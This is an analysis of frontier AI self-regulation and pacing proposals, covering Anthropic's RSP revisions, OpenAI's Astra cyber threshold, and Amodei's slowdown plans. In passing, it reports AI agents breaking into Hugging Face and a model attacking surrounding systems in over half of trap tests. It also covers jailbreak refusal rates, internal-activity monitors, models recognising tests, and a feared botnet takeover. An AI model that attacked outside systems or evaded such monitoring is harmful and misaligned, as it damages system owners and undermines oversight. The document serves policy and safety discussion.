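With no halt in force, companies set most of the limits on frontier AI themselves. These limits usually appear in a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's published rules tying further development or release to safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first RSP in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI.

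### How an if-then commitment works

An RSP consists of if-then commitments. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and tests its models for it as they become stronger. If a model has the capability and the required safeguards are not in place, the company must withhold the model or stop training until they are. A company that doubts its models will ever be dangerous gives up little by promising this, so people who disagree about the risk can support the same rule.

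Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2, which covered the company's models at the time, and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. When it replaced the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would require. It had expected some of the later safeguards to be too hard for one company, and had hoped that governments would by then see the danger and help.

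For such a policy to prevent a catastrophe, danger has to increase in steps that the company can measure, tests have to detect it in time, and the company has to accept what it would lose by stopping. The 2023 policy set numerical rules for the first two. Anthropic was to test a model every time its effective compute (the computation used to train it, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to turn positive at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger started at 600 units, the tests should turn positive at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but the next test would come at 396, which is above the warning level and still below 600.

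This works only if someone knows roughly where the dangerous level is. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its 2024 tests in one field to provide the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, it replaced the figure with a requirement to argue, based on all the evidence, that a model was still far enough from the threshold. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged the added risk minimal. The delay hardly matters, but a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe.

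RSPs had exceptions to the commitment to stop from the beginning. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the exception METR suggested when it introduced RSPs in 2023. A careful company could keep scaling if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried every other way of preventing the danger, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first exception was narrower and applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened it, as Williams and Freund point out. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also have to press the US government to act.

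### The argument over RSPs in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Soares of MIRI reviewed the safety policies that leading companies had published for a British government summit on AI. He found them far from adequate and thought companies should stop scaling rather than set conditions for it.

Hubinger responded to the wider campaign for a pause with a post calling RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that an open-ended pause leaves unclear what would end it, whereas an RSP sets conditions for both stopping and resuming. He expected companies to adopt such rules first and governments to then turn them into law.

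Paul Christiano helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) and promoted it. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that good RSPs could dramatically reduce risk. He thought even Anthropic's preliminary RSP helped, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures were late. But he did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation.

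Karnofsky (2023), then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause at once if the decision were his alone, but that he was less sure about a pause that only some developers joined. He favoured RSPs partly because people who thought the danger small could also agree to stop under stated conditions. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

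Soares and his opponents therefore disagreed about whether voluntary conditions would lead towards binding ones or take their place, not about whether self-regulation should be permanent.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The framework has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High" in a dangerous field, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

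The 2025 revision added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, follows the same pattern, with thresholds called critical capability levels. In 2025 the company added that it might not adopt the measures unless other developers adopted similar ones. By that spring, all three companies had reserved some right to do less if a competitor did less, so one careless developer near the frontier could give each of them grounds to relax its rules.

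### Biological weapons and ASL-3

The threshold for biological and chemical weapons has tested the mechanism longest. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic activated the corresponding ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but Karnofsky explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

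Half of ASL-3 concerns how the model is used. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that scan what users type and what the model writes and block dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers. This required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to keep the classifiers fast and cheap to run, staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and other companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the RSP, although he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

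The other half concerns theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy the weights. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from ordinary security work. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required, and some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access. In version 2.2 of the policy, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that would-be attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing the public model's safeguards than by stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but the standard constrains Anthropic only weakly if the company can narrow it just before having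 to meet it.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

A test can be good at ruling out danger but poor at confirming it. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. A model that could help would pass a knowledge test 99% of the time, but one that couldn't would still pass 90% of the time, because knowing the biology is not the same as guiding someone through laboratory work. Failing the test would lower the estimated chance of danger from 30% to about 4%, while passing would raise it only to about 32%.

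Better evidence takes longer to gather. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince governments. Anthropic could install filters on suspicion because they were a manageable burden, but suspicion is a much weaker basis for stopping development for years or asking competitors to stop.

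### Version 3.0

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

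Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to be safe. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves and malicious employees could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to less at that level. It promises to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results.

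It also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic promises to grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers the company's released models and its riskiest internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors, must both approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine the full report only if the public version omits important information and a model is "highly capable", meaning it crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

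Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
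| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of making a convincing safety case, all five would make one only about a third of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one would fail to, and Anthropic would have no obligation to delay unless it had a clear lead.

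Arguments about added risk can also be used to justify every company continuing, even when the total risk is high. Suppose six companies together create a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the chance would fall to 19% if any one of them withdrew. Each could truthfully report that it adds only one percentage point, and all six could continue. Anthropic must at least disclose the total risk as well as its own share.

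### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic had amended version 3.0 four times by July. The table lists every version and is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, and on Williams and Freund.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, with a stop if safeguards are missing |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Overall argument in place of fixed tests; up to six months between full assessments instead of three; wider exception for rivals' conduct |
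| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and AI research; end of the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment removed; roadmaps and Risk Reports introduced |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; explicit freedom to pause in other circumstances |
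| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new kinds of weapon redefined around replacing scarce specialists |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; completely unredacted reports for at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance |

The threshold for AI research matters most to people who fear recursive self-improvement. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy set the lower of two thresholds at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold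 and kept only a much higher one.

Under version 3.4, a model crosses the remaining threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress, achieving two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace. Anthropic specifies that a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to a third of its old rate without AI, and AI kept it at the old rate, this would not cross the threshold even though AI had tripled the pace.

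Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. This definition is defensible, but the external review and promised delays depend on the threshold, and AI could do most of a company's research before reaching it. The Trust's power to request an earlier review, added in April, partly makes up for this.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was at the Critical level for hacking, where its strictest rules apply. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused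 any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI had already slowed down after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for the company's latest models, with its largest planned training run still on hold. New monitors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The monitors add about 20% to the cost of the computation they check.

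OpenAI had its test results by 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built one attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and another that took full control of a hardened operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning.

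OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example so far of an if-then commitment causing a delay. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* notes that the Critical threshold had been theoretical until then. OpenAI tested for a named capability, held back work that lacked the matching safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

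The case is weaker evidence that thresholds give enough warning. OpenAI discovered what Astra could do only after training it, and only then extended monitoring to all of its work with software tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a different model, which OpenAI had not placed at the Critical level. The company had underestimated that model's abilities, so nobody was monitoring it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged to reporters (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

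An attacker who keeps trying could also get past a refusal rate of 91.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The true figure should be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses other filters and monitors suspicious accounts. But the safety of the release depends on those additional safeguards.

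The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical safety report on the model, includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The institute also tested how well people could monitor the model. However, OpenAI made the final judgement itself, and under the framework neither organisation could have prevented the release.

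In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had found that the new models were easier to trick than earlier ones and had adjusted which requests they refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached that level, but doubts that its safeguards would be enough when they mattered most.

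### Was version 3.0 a broken promise?

Karnofsky went to Anthropic to work mainly on the RSP and led the work on version 3.0. He says he wanted RSPs to make companies prepare safeguards urgently, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of the main aims. He thinks fear of public embarrassment can achieve much of what he wanted without any threat to stop training.

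Karnofsky's main complaint is that the old policy set goals nobody could meet. At the next thresholds, Anthropic would probably have had to protect its models from major governments' hackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND has described its highest security standard as "currently not possible". He says Anthropic's staff lost the urgency they had felt about ASL-3 as a result. He compares the new goals to a personal record, because a runner trying to beat one will run faster than a runner trying to break the world record.

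Karnofsky also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. Some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity, and while the evidence remained ambiguous, outsiders would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to the company, which created pressure to find that the model hadn't. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure. Removing the penalty makes an honest finding easier, but it also reduces the finding's effect on what the company does.

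Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's piece asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

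Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They feared it would make the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, and other companies would weaken their rules without adding anything in return. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer an open admission to either, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still complain that the company mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

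Anthropic changed its policy before the old version had required it to stop, and the old version allowed such changes. But Anthropic had called the RSP a public commitment, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone if necessary. People who relied on that impression have good reason to feel misled, even though the exception was in a footnote.

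### MIRI, better thresholds, or law

The timing of the change supports MIRI's position. Anthropic's leaders expected to reach the next thresholds soon, concluded that the required safeguards were unattainable, and removed the obligation to stop before it could take effect. Someone who expected companies to follow only commercial incentives would have predicted this. Karnofsky himself does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's delays that August are only a small exception because they lasted weeks and followed a break-in as well as a test result.

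However, MIRI's central claim is that lessons from weaker models will fail once a model is able to take over, and a change in one company's rules is not evidence for or against this. The ASL-3 safeguards also show that a company will meet a costly standard if it can stay competitive while doing so.

Karnofsky's explanation, that the early thresholds and safeguards were badly designed, is partly right. OpenAI went from suspicion to a firm finding about Astra in 25 days, while nine months of work did not settle how much Anthropic's models would help someone make a biological weapon. Attacks on software are easier to judge because a tester can run one on an isolated computer and see whether it works, which nobody can safely do with a biological weapon. Misalignment is probably even harder to test for, since the model may recognise the test. Choosing measurable thresholds would therefore help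 most with hacking and least with misalignment, the danger that worries MIRI.

Even with clearer thresholds, stopping would still put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI got a clear answer about Astra and believed it could build adequate safeguards within weeks. No company has yet had to act on a clear finding of danger when the safeguards were years away and its rivals were close behind.

The competitive problem is a strong reason for law, which can bind rivals at the same time. Christiano warned in 2023 that voluntary policies would not be enough, and Karnofsky now agrees that society cannot leave the matter to companies. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is adequate. Williams and Freund thought in March that the company was not lobbying for regulation as hard as its own argument implied it should. Amodei's November proposal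 to let governments block unsafe models partly addresses their criticism.

California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but if the law mainly requires a company to have a framework and follow it, the company can weaken its obligations by rewriting the framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

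A stronger law would also have to deal with ambiguous test results, and its effect would depend on whether regulators had to prove a model dangerous or developers had to prove it safe. In the first case, most models with ambiguous results would go ahead. In the second, many would have to wait, perhaps for years, and the result could come close to MIRI's halt. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers have shown little interest in treating AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe.

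## Slowing development without stopping it

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. It is meant to bind every leading developer, as a halt would, so that a careful company doesn't lose its place by waiting. It also relies, as an RSP does, on what people learn as development continues. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

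In the worked cases, pacing raises *s*, the years of extra preparation available while development continues. Under an RSP, that extra time is limited to one company's lead, whereas pacing would give the whole industry more time. Two more years would cut the risk in case B from 9% to about 3%, but in case A only from 92% to 89%. Pacing therefore appeals mainly to people who think preparation works quickly and that developers are running out of time for it.

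### The employees' letter

Staff at the companies campaigned for pacing AI development before their chief executives proposed a plan. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far AI had taken over building AI. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier, according to Scientific American. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, for slowing or pausing development, but gave few specifics.

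In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter released in late July, employees of frontier companies wrote that those companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared and 1,376 by 12 August, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026).

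The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow down, although Deseret News described it as a request to slow down. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz says he thinks so many senior people signed because the request was limited. They included Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. In an early count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, based on LinkedIn employee numbers.

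The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports three objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the companies could just stop. Others suspected big companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller rivals. The letter partly answers Sinofsky, since the other companies would not slow down if one stopped, but it offers Catalini only the hope that governments will find an answer.

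### Amodei's two reasons

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation. He feared this process would become too fast for people to understand and control. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, and other companies, including his own, had had less severe incidents. But Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

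He still thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models provide plenty to study. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology.

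Bostrom prefers a late pause for much the same reason. The argument is less convincing when applied to 2023. The employees complained that the world lacks the tools to slow down, and governments could have spent those years building inspection systems and negotiating with China, even without a powerful model to study.

### Evaluators, antitrust law and China

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because supervisors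 sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

Pacing depends on such access because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms let evaluators publish their findings without its editorial control, and that the company can redact only material that is sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons. The commercial exception could matter a good deal, because competitors would need to know how fast a company is progressing and by what methods, which is the information it would most like to keep secret. Evaluators also have no power to stop anything themselves.

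The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Antitrust law is an obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact to postpone the next generation of models could look like a cartel. According to an article in Lawfare, uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Law firms have begun to advise on these risks, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers such advice.

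A week before Amodei's essay, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate this kind of pact, with outside verification. A law would be safer for them, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with a competitor. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. The deal Amodei has in mind would ban dangerous uses such as designing biological weapons, require safety tests before release, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He would also keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic had just accused people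 linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. According to Qubit, Amodei sounded sceptical about the third step.

### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already spoken in July of a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He now agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right" (TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* quotes both men). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

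On 14 September, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that he also argued that "whoever wins with AI wins", that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and that Vice President JD Vance made Sinofsky's point more bluntly: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Some Democrats thought the plan too weak. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal liability for developers, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

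The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead during the slowdown and to protect that lead with export controls. A Chinese official could fully accept the warnings about AI's dangers and still consider the proposal a bad deal for China.

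The American government's position has since softened a little. Amodei credits the White House with setting up the incident hotline with China and with recommending, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

### Five principles for a law

In Part 2 of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

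1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they started to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
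4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block models that passed one without matching improvements in safety.

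The most important extension is to cover training and internal use as well as released models. A rule that covers only releases does nothing about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei would also let regulators act against an "unacceptable risk". This power is broader than the one in the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, which would let the commerce secretary suspend development only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

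### How a speed limit could work

The most direct speed limit would cap how fast capabilities grow, but there is no agreement on a unit of capability or a normal rate of growth. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has a plan for keeping people in control that would need such a cap. According to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

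A waiting period avoids part of the problem by limiting the feedback from one model to the next. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If developers must wait 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, they can complete at most about four such generations a year. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26.

The wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers go on working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *f* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

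delay = *W*·(1 − 1/*f*).

If each new model speeds up research by a quarter (*f* = 1.25), a 90-day wait delays research by 18 days, which adds up to about three and a half months over six generations of models. The delay grows if each model is a larger improvement on the last, but it approaches the full 90 days per generation only when the old model is nearly useless by comparison.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used a more detailed model and got results of a similar size. They assumed the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small. In their median projection, a wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months and delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They stress that these estimates are very uncertain.

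Enforcing even this rule would require difficult judgements. Amodei's limit applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by splitting one large advance into several small ones. Five successive improvements of 4% compound to nearly 22%, though none might look significant alone. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each update with the last model that had completed its wait, and they would still need a reliable measure of capability.

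The exemption for safety work would also be hard to enforce. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly as an alignment method, but it also made chatbots far more useful to customers. If evaluators found staff using a new model on a similar project, they would have to decide which purpose counted. At a company where AI writes most of the code, they would also have to check that engineers had gone back to the older model for everything that might improve the next one.

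Lifland and colleagues would rather cap the computation that companies may spend on AI research. Regulators can count chips and hours more easily than they can judge capability or purpose. But better methods would let researchers achieve more within the cap, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which target danger directly, but he has proposed no values for them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, object that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Anthropic's nine months of inconclusive work on biological weapons suggest that the worry is realistic.

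### Whether the time would be enough

In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. By Lifland's estimate, his waiting period would provide two to five months of that. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from thresholds that nobody has set yet.

A slowdown confined to the United States also has an upper limit. According to Qubit, Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the news aggregator Freedom Bunker, reports that in Part 2 he puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Even if the companies used their whole lead, they would barely reach the lower end of the slowdown he wants. Export controls might lengthen the lead. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, as Anthropic alleges, slower frontier development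 in the United States would slow them too. But a second year would probably need an agreement with China, the step Amodei trusts least.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

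The disagreement depends partly on how low the risk has to be. In September Amodei wrote of greatly reducing it, and in November he wrote of making it "very small". The second aim can require a much longer delay, even for someone hopeful about alignment, as in Case B. There, two extra years reduce the risk from 9% to 3%, but reducing it to 1% takes more than four.

### Why MIRI and ControlAI think slowing is not enough

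MIRI also describes its aim as delay, but one that lasts "for as long as necessary". A year or two would be enough only if researchers happened to solve alignment in that time.

Soares reviewed the employees' letter clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reprints. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He welcomed its admissions that society might need to buy time and that capabilities might escape human control. He objected mainly to the phrase "emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean present break-ins, though some signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. He also questioned how much security measures and oversight would help once AI was rapidly improving itself. By his account, some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20%, and others put it above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like this about whether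 a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

The bridge comparison is effective because even a 2% chance of collapse would be enough to justify closing a bridge, so no one has to accept MIRI's estimate. The comparison is weaker as a guide to policy because a single authority can close a bridge and drivers can usually go another way, whereas a government that stopped AI development at home would still face whatever other countries built.

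In June, Alex Amadori of ControlAI criticised an earlier Amodei essay, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment, and must do so globally (Amadori, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*). Amodei's November principles partly meet the first demand, because regulators could block training, but they don't meet the demand for global restrictions. Another ControlAI article from June, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, argued that companies were still pursuing superintelligence at full speed, whatever they said about slowing down.

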